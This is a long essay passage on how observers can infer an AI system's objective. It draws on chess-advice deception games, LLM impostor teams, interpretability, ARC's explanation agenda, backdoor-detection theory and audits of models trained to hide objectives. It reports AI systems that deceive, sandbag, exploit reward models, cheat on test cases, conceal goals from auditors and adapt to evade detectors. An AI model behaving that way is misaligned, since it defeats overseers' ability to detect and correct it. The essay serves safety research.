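An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its objective than a perfect one. A perfect agent always takes the better option, whether it is slightly better or much better. If an agent makes more mistakes when its options are close in value, an observer can use those mistakes to estimate how far apart the options are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that, for agents with a particular kind of randomness in their choices, an observer can recover the reward function up to a constant. The observer must see the agent act with two different degrees of patience, or in environments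 that differ enough. But this only works if the observer is right about the form of the randomness, and Skalse and colleagues point out that people don't make mistakes in exactly the way these models assume.

### Assuming that the agent is sane

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could get them from observation and a preference for simplicity alone. One example is the assumption that a man who drops his phone in a lake didn't want it there.

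These assumptions solve the problem of the minus signs. An observer who assumes that strong chess engines are good at achieving their goals can rule out the possibility that a winning engine is trying to lose and failing. She may be wrong in an unusual case, but Armstrong and Mindermann see no way to avoid such assumptions, and they hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

The assumptions people use to understand each other may not suit machines. These assumptions vary even among people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Carlsmith can be confident about his friend Bob partly because he knows what it is like to be a person, but he has no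 such knowledge of a neural network.

Knowing how a system was trained only partly helps developers identify its objective. If they reward an engine for winning, an engine with two minus signs, one on its goal and one on its choice of moves, wins just as often and earns the same reward. Similarly, training that rewards a language model for good behaviour also rewards a model that behaves well so that it will be deployed.

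An observer can apply assumptions about rationality to whatever a system does, even if it recognises a test, whereas the maze experiments depend on keeping it from doing so. These assumptions let her dismiss the idea that the engine is trying to lose, because it would have to be absurdly bad at getting what it wants. But they don't help with Christiano's example of a system that behaves well in every evaluation because it wants to be deployed, since that is what a sane and competent system with that objective would do.

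## What happens when a stronger player hides its aim?

Nobody has yet observed a machine that is far smarter than people and pretends to be on their side. Researchers could build one limited to chess, where programs already play far better than any human and the worst outcome is a lost game. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes doing this with *oracles*, AI systems that can affect the world only by sending messages.

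Miller and colleagues propose a setup in which a woman plays chess against an equal opponent and, before each move, receives advice from a program much stronger than either player. The program has one fixed aim, either that she win or that she lose. She knows how likely each aim is, but not which one her program has. The odds are bad enough that she would do better to ignore all the advice than to follow all of it. Miller and colleagues ask whether she can do better still by following some of it.

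A player who couldn't judge advice at all could easily work out when to obey an oracle that might be unfriendly. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of *N* doors, where the oracle knows the right door and the player has no idea. If she guesses, she wins one time in *N*, and if she obeys, she wins whenever the oracle is friendly. With ten doors, she should therefore obey an oracle that has only an 11% chance of being friendly. In chess, bad advice can ruin a good position, but she can partly judge the advice herself. Miller and colleagues would train an AI player to make the best use of such advice, then find how low the chance of friendliness could fall before it ignored the oracle. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for people than one of 20%.

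Both kinds of oracle need her to believe them. A hostile one can't fool her with obviously terrible moves, and if it suggests good ones, she may reach such a strong position that she can win without it. The best move sometimes looks bizarre to a human, and a friendly oracle can't vouch for itself, because a hostile one could say exactly the same things. The friendly oracle may have to stick to moves whose point she can see, and she then loses some of the benefit of its skill because she doubts its motive.

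### Alex wins and picks the wrong man

In 2023 some users of an internet forum tried a version of this with human advisers. Yudkowsky had suggested on Facebook that someone give a weak player three expert advisers, two of them liars, and see whether the player improves.

*Deception Chess* is the organiser's account of the first game. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900. He had three advisers, all rated about 1500 to 1600. The organiser advised him honestly, while Adam and Aphyer tried to make him lose. Alex's opponent was a chess program that the organiser put at 1200 to 1300. By the usual rating formula, a player 400 points weaker than his opponent scores about 9%, so Alex would probably have lost on his own.

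He won, and said afterwards that he had recognised many of the advisers' suggestions as good moves he wouldn't otherwise have considered. He also said that judging whether a suggestion improved his position was much easier than finding the best move himself. This directly supports the idea that checking is easier than finding, at least when the advisers are rated a few hundred points above the player.

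But when Alex had to say which adviser was honest, he put 70% on Aphyer, who was lying. He could follow the moves well enough to win, but he was wrong about what his adviser wanted. This is the reverse of losing to an engine, where the player knows what the engine wants but can't follow its moves.

This was partly because he didn't try very hard to read motives. He evaluated the moves rather than testing the advisers, though he did note who had recommended a move that turned out badly. But judging the moves more accurately wouldn't always have shown him whom to trust. At move 21, the organiser wanted him to bring his queen to the centre of the board. Aphyer privately agreed that this was best, so he argued against it, warning that the queen might get trapped, a danger he had made up. Alex took his advice, and when the players checked the game with an engine, they found that the queen really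 could have been trapped. The liar had saved Alex from a blunder that the honest adviser had recommended and that might have lost the game, so an observer who understood the position perfectly would have trusted the wrong person.

A few moves later the organiser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position. Everyone was suspicious, and Alex played something else. The organiser wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to leave out good moves that looked suspicious. Miller and colleagues expected a friendly oracle to have this difficulty.

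Adam did much better than Alex at spotting the honest adviser, and by the end he was 90% sure it was the organiser. He was the stronger player, but he also had an easier question, because he knew he was lying himself and so had only two people to choose between.

### Max loses and picks the right ones

In the second game the player, Max, was new to chess. His three advisers were all rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. Conor was honest, and Blake and Henri were not. The opponent was a program with an official rating of 1400, which the organiser again thought was too high.

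Max had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers meant. He was also afraid of running out of time. At move 22, Blake suggested that Max take a rook with his knight. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max took the rook at once and lost his queen. Twelve moves later he was checkmated.

After the game, Max was sure that Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when the organiser told him, he picked Henri as the other with 90% confidence. The second game was therefore the opposite of the first, because Max was right about his advisers' motives but lost. It isn't clear when he became sure about Blake, though, and losing a queen on someone's advice is strong evidence about the adviser. If he worked it out only then, he learned the motive from the result, too late to use it.

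The organiser found it worrying that the liars did better in the game with the wider gap in skill. The advisers could hardly discuss more than the next move or two with Max, so they argued about general strategy, which made it harder for Conor to justify his suggestions. The organiser also thought that confusion over notation and lack of time made the game a poorer test. One reader disagreed, saying that people who take advice from a much more capable AI will also be confused and in a hurry, and that a good adviser should be able to handle this.

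Neither game is strong evidence. The organiser ran only two, and had wanted a larger gap in skill for the first. The deceivers in that game spent the first half mostly giving good advice to build trust. Aphyer had planned to betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game ended before he could. He thinks he could quite likely have sabotaged Alex if the program had held out for another 15 moves. He also thinks he played his part too badly for anyone to learn much about a superhuman deceiver from the game.

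Alex had left open whether testing the advisers would have worked better. *AI debate*, an exercise that Richard Willis posted on the same forum in November 2023, gives a little evidence. Willis set two chess positions and wrote the arguments of a truthful and a deceptive "AI" for each. For one position, readers could question both AIs, and a reader who guessed his own rating at about 1450 questioned them at length. He tried out their answers on a board, used one AI to check the other, and pretended he would ignore them both to see how they would respond. He ended up 75% confident in the deceptive AI and played its move. An engine scored that move as leaving him the equivalent of about two pawns behind, while the truthful AI's move would have left him about two pawns ahead.

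He concluded that he had been far too confident. All his traps concerned one possible reply to the liar's move, and the flaw was in a different reply, which he had never asked about. When he looked at that line with an engine, he still couldn't see why it was bad after six moves. To catch the lie by questioning, he needed some idea of where the chess was wrong. (Willis was playing both AIs and guessed that the threat was a bluff, so two separate advisers might have been easier to catch out.)

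### A team with an impostor

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, studied deceptive advice in chess on a much larger scale, with language models instead of people. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed each move and then voted on four options from the chess engine Stockfish, which ranged from the best available move to a bad one. They played against a version of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 2200.

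In some settings, one of the four was an impostor that tried to get the team to play badly. In others, one member was honest but weak at chess. Le Mercier and colleagues also tried warning the team that there might be an impostor. They ran 20 games in each of 14 settings and measured the team's final advantage in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. The table gives the median for eight of them.

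| Team | No warning | Warned of a possible impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest members | +198 | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest member | +91 | +64 |
| One impostor, early version | −116 | +72 |
| One impostor, improved version | −284.5 | +145 |

Without a warning, the team lost 107 centipawns, about the value of a pawn, when it had a weak but honest member, and the overall difference from a fully honest team wasn't statistically significant. It lost 314 with the early impostor and 482.5 with the improved one. The impostors were as good at chess as their teammates, so their motive did more damage than the weak member's lack of skill.

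Le Mercier and colleagues gave Gemini the complete discussions and asked it to find the impostors. It missed 61% of them, mainly because it judged members honest if they seemed to argue in good faith for a plausible move. Teams warned of a possible impostor did much better against real ones. But when there was no impostor, members assumed there was one and accused each other, and a few even concluded that they must be the impostor themselves.

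This allows a rough answer to a question like the one Miller and colleagues asked about oracles: how likely must deception be before suspicion is worth its price? The warning cost an honest team 151.5 centipawns and gained a team with the improved impostor 429.5. If we treat these medians as averages, it pays when the chance of an impostor is above

151.5 / (151.5 + 429.5) ≈ 26%.

For the early impostor, which did less damage, the figure is about 45%.

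Le Mercier and colleagues trained a separate detector, a small language model, on discussions in which they had already marked the impostors. It did far better than the team. When they let it silently expel any player it flagged, it removed the improved impostor in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average, and the team finished 262 centipawns ahead. Its training discussions had not included these versions of the impostor. This is encouraging for the argument from motives, because the detector didn't have to find good chess moves to tell who was trying to spoil them.

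But it needed thousands of examples labeled with the right answer, and nobody can supply these for the motives of a new and more capable kind of AI. Le Mercier and colleagues also found that a much simpler detector, which looked only at words and pairs of words, stopped working once the impostors adapted to it. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching impostors and sparing honest members. The impostors were copies of the same model as their teammates, so the study didn't test how a team would cope with a deceiver much stronger than itself.

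### Robots that want to be understood

Engineers who build robots to work beside people want the opposite. When a robot arm reaches towards a table, the person next to it needs to know which object it is going for in time to avoid a collision. Anca Dragan and colleagues call a robot's motion *legible* if someone who has seen only part of it can quickly and confidently infer the goal. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) adopts this definition.

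Legible motion differs from *predictable* motion, which is what a person would expect if she already knew the goal, usually the shortest path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two neighbouring targets. A straight line is efficient and predictable, but for much of the way it could lead to either target. An early curve to one side takes longer but reveals the goal sooner.

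We can put numbers on this with the rule in the 2020 work. Let two cups stand 60 cm in front of the robot's hand and 20 cm apart, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup. If an observer starts with no preference between the two, the odds she should give the right-hand cup are

e^d,

where *d* is how much farther the hand is from the left cup than from the right one. (I have measured *d* in units of 10 cm. A different unit would change the figures but not which path is more legible.) Halfway along the straight path, the hand is only 3 cm farther from the left cup, and the observer should put 58% on the right one. If the hand first swings out 20 cm to the right, then by the halfway point it is 11 cm farther from the left cup, and she should put 75% on the right one. The whole movement is now 68 cm long, where the straight path was 61.

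The robot uses 7 cm of movement to make its intent clear. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier experiments have confirmed that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better, and it can also make people trust the robot more and feel safer around it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) restates the drawback that exaggerated movements can be less predictable.

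The observer reaches her 75% by assuming that the robot isn't trying to mislead her. If she thought it might be, she couldn't take the swing to the right at face value, however clear it looked.

### The price of hiding

An ordinary chess engine's wins are good evidence of its aim partly because it chooses its moves without regard to what anyone will conclude from them. The robot gives up some efficiency to make its aim easier to infer from its actions. A deceptive adviser has a reason to make its own aim harder to infer, and the simplest way to appear honest is to give the advice an honest adviser would give.

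This limits the harm that a deceiver can do. While Aphyer was building trust, he was also helping Alex win, and the game ended before he could undo any of that help. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a mathematical model of delegating decisions to an AI that may be helpful or hostile, contains a similar limit. If the hostile AI recommended harmful treatments too often, the person relying on it would no longer have a reason to follow its recommendations.

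If a deceiver has to earn trust by giving good advice, how much this protects people depends on how much damage one betrayal can do. Suppose each piece of good advice is worth 1 point to the person who gets it, and a deceiver has to give 20 of them before she trusts it. If she then loses 15 points in the betrayal, she still comes out 5 ahead, and a deceiver that understood this would have no reason to try. If she loses 10,000, the 20 points hardly matter to either of them. An AI system waiting for a chance to seize control could give good advice for years and still gain from the betrayal.

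People can change these incentives to some extent by keeping the stakes of each decision low, so that a betrayal isn't worth the wait, or by using debate, in which a second adviser gains by exposing the first. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments outside chess in which a judge heard either one adviser, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time, or two who argued for opposite answers. The judges were more accurate with two. But a judge still has to be able to tell which adviser is right. Max had one adviser urging him to take the rook and another begging him not to, and he had neither the time nor the skill at chess to tell who was right.

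## Can an objective be read from a network whose knowledge we cannot follow?

Max couldn't look inside Blake's head to find out why he was recommending a terrible move, but a neural network's developers can look inside it as much as they like, because a computer stores every weight and activation as a number. According to the objection from alien concepts, they won't understand what they see. But they might not have to understand most of it if they only want to know the system's objective.

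In 2022, Erik Jenner gave the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It searches through possible continuations using a *value function*, which estimates how good each position is. Before a game starts, a person who knows this can predict from how the program works that it will win, though she can't predict any of its moves.

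Beren Millidge adds that if a system's planner, world model and value function are separate parts, people need to read only some of them. Most of the alien knowledge would presumably be in the world model, the system's representation of how things are and what its actions will do, and people would not need to read that part.

This might have settled the argument about whether AlphaGo aimed to win by a large margin or just to win, which spectators couldn't tell from the board. Suppose someone had shown its winner-predicting network two finished games, one that Black won by half a point and one that Black won by twenty points. If the network rated them equally, that person could have concluded that the margin didn't matter to AlphaGo, without knowing why any move was good.

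Finished games are the easy case, though. In the middle of a game, a value function's estimate reflects both the program's objective and what it has learned about achieving it. A chess program's estimate goes up when it captures a queen, even though its objective is to win the game. A machine that runs a company never reaches a final position, and its estimate would probably go up when it had more money, whatever the money was for. To find out whether the machine valued money for its own sake, people would have to learn what the estimate depended on, which could mean having to understand the world model after all.

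Jenner's observer also starts out knowing that AlphaZero's value function estimates the chance of winning, because DeepMind trained it to do that. If she found an unlabelled value function in a network that nobody had explained to her, she would first have to work out what it measured.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes between collecting clues about what a network is doing, which he calls "ersatz interpretability," and fully understanding it. He expects clues to remain useful even for machines far more intelligent than people. For example, researchers can train a classifier on a machine's activations to get a strong hint that it is thinking about blueberries, and he would like a classifier for every word in the dictionary. He is more pessimistic about full understanding. He says he will never really understand some of the concepts in the physicist Ed Witten's head, even though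 Witten is human.

Another researcher replied that these are two ends of a spectrum, since better explanations account for more of what decides a model's behaviour. But a third commenter pointed out that clues tend to describe the typical case, while full understanding would also cover the rare case where an odd mechanism leads to a bad decision. A classifier that is right 99% of the time is good for identifying blueberries, but if a hidden objective rarely affects a system's behaviour, a classifier with the same accuracy could miss every case where it does.

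### The queen that comes out early

Millidge's suggestion only works if the network has a separate part that holds its objective. An example from Dennett makes the existence of such a part look less certain. A chess programmer once criticised a rival's program to him by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no instruction, in any form, to bring the queen out early. The habit came from the program's other workings.

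Someone who searched that program for a part that encoded the goal of getting the queen out would have found nothing. She would have been wrong to conclude that the program had no such tendency, as she could have learned by watching it play for an afternoon.

AlphaZero is a favourable case because its designers separated the search from the value function. Other strong chess programs don't have this division. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without explicit search, taking in a position and putting out a probability for each move. Such a network may still do some sort of planning, as Jenner and colleagues found in a different one. But nobody built in a separate planner, so researchers would have to find out where any planning happens, and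 whether it happens in one place, before they could set it aside and read the objective from what is left.

### What chess networks know

Researchers often look for concepts in a network by training a *probe*, a small program, to recognise from the activations alone whether a chess position has some feature, such as a well-placed knight. McGrath and colleagues showed in 2022 that AlphaZero's network represents concepts like those human players use, though it learned the game without human help.

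Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, and looked for directions that could explain why AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. They kept the directions that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. Then they tested whether a second AI system could learn each concept and use it to choose better moves, and discarded those it couldn't learn.

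Finally, they showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. In one position, most players would use a rook to take a pawn or piece on the edge of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to its own back row to regroup its forces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's choices, the grandmasters got better at finding such moves.

This is some comfort to anyone worried about alien concepts, because people could learn several that nobody had taught before. But there were only four pupils, all among the best players in the world. Schut and colleagues had also excluded the concepts that seemed hardest to teach, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn.

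Lomasov and colleagues got less comforting results when they trained probes to detect six human concepts, including control of the centre and outposts for knights, at four depths in their 18-layer network. In the early layers, the best probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, where guessing between two equally likely answers would get 50%. They conclude that the network's representations change from human-like to alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

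Another possible explanation is that the network has used the information by then and no longer needs it. Similarly, a cook who has decided what to make can stop keeping the contents of the fridge in mind without her thinking becoming alien.

The probes were less accurate on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings are useless. The paper's summary gives the loss of accuracy as 10–20%, but its detailed results show smaller drops, between 1 and 12 percentage points, for probes trained on ordinary chess.

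All of this research studies what chess networks know rather than what they are trying to do. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero's plans have the same final goal in every position, which is to get the best result it can, and they look for the smaller goals that serve it. They could take the final goal for granted because everybody already knew it. The experiments are relevant to the claim that people can't follow a machine's plans, but nobody has tested whether someone who doesn't know chess could find the objective in these networks' weights.

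### An explanation that never mentions trying

If a network's objective might not be in any particular place, perhaps people shouldn't try to locate it. Christiano's plan for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described in *Returning to ARC* (2026), would avoid this problem. ARC wants *mechanistic explanations*, which would let a computer predict what a network will do by analysing its workings instead of running it many times. No person would read these explanations. They would be mathematical objects, perhaps as large as the network itself, that a computer uses to answer questions.

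A reader asked what such an explanation would look like for a chess engine. Christiano replied that it should give the engine's chance of beating a particular opponent from a particular position, using less computation than playing enough games to find out. The reader then asked how it could reveal that an engine had decided not to play well. Christiano said the word "trying" would never appear in the explanation's output, but the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where the engine wasn't trying.

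The engine in the earlier chess arithmetic wins 99% of its games but tries to lose if each side has promoted a pawn to a knight. A million ordinary wins did not reveal this behavior. With a good enough explanation, a computer could estimate the engine's chances throughout a game, and the estimate would drop sharply once both sides had made that promotion. Christiano also thinks an explanation should help people find such positions in advance, by identifying the assumptions the engine's good performance depends on and looking for ways to break them.

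For a more powerful system, Christiano would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated this incident. That probability should jump when the system starts trying to take over, but it wouldn't if the system could take over in a way that an investigation would never notice. He suggests asking instead what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to questions like that would be a huge step, though "still far from bulletproof."

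This would help with a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. An explanation depends on how the system arrives at its behaviour, so it could show that the system would act differently after the test.

People would still have to choose the right questions, which is easy in chess because everyone agrees on what counts as a win. Another reader doubted that anyone could ever tell from a network's workings whether it was serving people properly. To judge whether an employee did what her manager intended, he said, you have to know what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken, and what the job did to other people. Not all of that is in the employee's head. Christiano accepts that the philosophically tangled part of the plan is referring to things in the world that nobody can define precisely, and that he doesn't have a complete account of it.

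### Two bets

Christiano says the plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. Suppose someone simulates billiard balls and is surprised to find that they spend more time on one side of the table. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the cause well enough to predict roughly what they saw. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this sort of belief the "no coincidence principle." Christiano thinks it is very likely also true of neural networks, which he regards as much more complicated than other computations but not different in kind.

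The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians can usually explain by hand the patterns they find by hand. Networks acquire their abilities through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so ARC hopes that a similar process could find the explanations with about as much computation as training takes. Christiano puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50." He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary, and says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it has tried.

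One commenter said this sounded like a bet that P equals NP. Christiano answered that his plan might well fail but had little to do with that question. The earlier argument that some harmless networks probably have no short certificate of harmlessness doesn't rule out his plan either. A certificate has to prove its claim, while ARC's explanations only have to give good estimates, which can still be wrong.

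### Barack and Obama

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had stopped believing in the plan. He gives the ambitious version roughly no chance of success. He has doubts about the first bet because nobody at ARC could find a simple reason why the Hadamard conjecture, a claim about certain grids of 1s and −1s, should be true. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect that it is. But he worries most about facts that networks learn from the world.

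GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama." The full reason involves an American election and a great deal of history, none of which is inside GPT-2, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept some facts about its training data without explaining them. Matolcsi asks what then stops people from also accepting, without explanation, that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to. If they accepted that, they could fail to notice that the model was deceptive.

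Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's view had become clearer. In a purely computational system, such as a chess engine playing a known opponent, ARC now aims to explain everything, including why losing a queen is so damaging, which it had once been prepared to treat as a brute fact. For facts about the outside world, it would prefer the simplest ones that suffice. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts shouldn't select it. This answer is reasonable in theory, and Christiano thinks ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain how networks behave in purely computational settings.

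Another of Matolcsi's objections bears directly on the argument from motives. He expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock it, though he doesn't know where they buy it or how it arrives. In a world full of people and machines with goals, he says, most events can't be explained concisely in any other way, so ARC's explanations will have to include steps that infer an outcome from an agent's goals and competence.

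Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and people check on the diamond through cameras. The cameras always show a diamond, and one explanation is that the system wants them to and is very competent. The losing chess player gives the same kind of explanation when she says that the engine was trying to win. But this explanation fits equally well whether the system protects the diamond or has let a thief take it and put a photograph in front of the lens. People need to know something about the system's plan to tell these cases apart. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would decide when an explanation in terms of goals was good enough.

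The same thing can happen if the guard hires people or builds another AI to help. Christiano agrees that the first system would then be uncertain about the second. He says ARC can't promise that later systems will be safe and can only give them the best methods it has.

### Planted exceptions

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to make the network hard to read. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, even someone who can inspect the whole model can't efficiently find some planted behaviours. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore considered an easier task. The defender only has to recognise the *trigger*, the input that sets off the planted behaviour, when it arrives, rather than find it beforehand.

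They set this up as a game. An attacker starts with a model that answers yes or no to any input. One input is then chosen at random as the trigger, and the attacker makes a second model that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. Half the time the defender gets the original model and a random input, and half the time she gets the altered model and its trigger. She can inspect the model and must say which case she is in.

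With unlimited computing power, she can take a sample of inputs, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered ones, and use the model's answers on them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. She repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the model's actual answer, she flags the input.

Her success depends on how flexible this kind of model is. Its *VC dimension*, *d*, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which models of that kind can give every possible combination of answers. A more flexible kind of model has a higher *d*, and its answers elsewhere tell her less about what it should answer here. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of being wrong is roughly proportional to

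d × ε,

up to the 50% she would get by guessing. If *d* is 1,000 and the attacker may change one answer in a million, the method in their proof is right about 98.5% of the time or more. If the attacker may change one answer in a thousand, it guarantees nothing better than a guess.

So it *helps* this defender if the planted behaviour is rare. Rarity made the thefts harder to find for the bank that tested its AI system in advance, but a defender who waits for the situation to arise doesn't have to search for it. And an attacker who wants to change the answer on the trigger while leaving nearly everything else alone has to build a very odd model, whose answer there doesn't fit the rest of its behaviour.

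But the general method takes far more time than real defenders have. Christiano and colleagues show that if a fast program can learn a given kind of model from examples, a fast defence exists for that kind. If the models can instead be any logic circuits of reasonable size, then under standard cryptographic assumptions an attacker can scramble them so thoroughly that no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing.

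Decision trees are an intermediate case, where the defence takes very little computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at the end of a branch. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs a long branch, because every extra test halves the share of random inputs that get that far. The defender can count the tests an input goes through and flag it if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 branches, the chance that a random input goes through 30 or more tests is below one in a million. The defender doesn't have to know what the tree is for or what any of the tests mean.

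People would like a similar check for motives, one that examines a model's internals without requiring an understanding of what the model knows. A large neural network has no obvious equivalent of a long branch. But the negative results about scrambled circuits may not apply to networks either, since no attacker runs a scrambling program on the network during ordinary training.

The game also requires the trigger to be random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender could not win, because nothing would distinguish the altered model from the original. A system that waits for a good opportunity to steal is more like an attacker who chooses the trigger. And if the system acquired its objective in training, there may never have been an honest version for the defender to compare it with.

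### How much reliability to expect

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped found mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the algorithms inside networks. He used to think this research was the only realistic way to get highly reliable protection against deceptive AI, because a clever system can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its thoughts would be much harder. In 2025 he wrote that he no longer held this view. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead."

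Nanda argues that interpretability has problems as deep as those of behavioural tests. Networks spread a single concept over many neurons, and the tools for separating concepts make errors and miss some of them. Researchers also have no known correct answers to check their findings against, so they can't be sure how much they have understood. Besides the parts with a clear structure, networks seem to contain a vast number of special cases and partly learned patterns. Nanda guesses that an important ability like deception would be in the clearly structured parts, but he can't be certain. A capable enough system might also learn to arrange its internals so that the tools can't read them.

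One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny pieces of a model that researchers had studied. Nanda worried that a model made of thousands of parts that each make sense might still do something unexpected when the parts work together.

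He still sees a role for interpretability. Probes take little enough computing power to run all the time, and they can trigger a slower, more careful check when something looks wrong. Even an unreliable check is useful if it fails in different cases from the others. Two checks that each catch 90% of bad behaviour will together catch 99% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still only 90% if they miss the same cases.

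Nanda also makes an exception for the case where huge numbers of AI systems do the research themselves, because he doesn't feel able to predict what would happen then. Otherwise, he thinks interpretability has a better chance of showing that a model is misaligned than of showing that it isn't. A researcher who looks for signs of deception and finds none may have missed them.

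## What have people found when they looked for a language model's motives?

Researchers can test whether they would miss a bad motive in a model by planting one first. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective tried to discover it.

The objective involved *reward models*, separate programs that developers often use to score a chatbot's answers during training in place of a human judge. Reward models make systematic mistakes. Suppose one gave extra marks to any poem that mentioned the sea. A chatbot whose only objective was high marks would put the sea into every poem, whatever the user had asked for. The model in the game exploited such mistakes, and Marks and colleagues had also trained it to conceal its objective.

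*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, so people can sometimes name an objective that a model has learned to hide. But in another game, described in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one team trained models to *sandbag*, which means doing worse on a test than they could. The opposing team tried ten ways of detecting this, some of which used the models' internals, and none worked reliably.

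### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

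The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many openings, which the tested model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some models, but did worse than the best tools that didn't. One, meant to make the tested model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

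The investigator's success also depended on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it caught 51.3% of the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession.

Even these figures are generous, since someone auditing a real model has nobody to tell her which of her ten guesses is right. But Sheshadri and colleagues think choosing among the guesses would be the easy part, since they found that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy and thinking of the right one is hard. For instance, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that reads the model's internals pointed to the format of programming-contest problems,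 yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. The investigator read summaries that described exactly this, but mistook it for flattery.

This supports the premise that judging is easier than producing, but it helps only an auditor who already has a candidate objective to judge. The woman with the divorce lawyer had a candidate after her friend suggested that he might want more billable hours. Nobody suggested an objective to the AI investigator, and it often failed to generate the right one.

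An investigator may not need to suspect a behaviour in advance if the model can be made to describe it. Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, that makes each of these models describe its own behaviour when asked. With the adapter attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

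They also tried the adapter on other researchers' Llama-based copy of the model from the 2025 game. The copy's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. But its answers never stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models. An auditor with only these answers would have a list of 16 odd habits and would still have to work out their purpose, much like a spectator who had noted all AlphaGo's slack moves.

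Such self-reports also seem hard to trust. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter entirely missed some of the behaviours in their tests and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own method detected all seven planted behaviours, but it needs the data that gave the model its behaviour, and it only roughly halves the rate of false reports.

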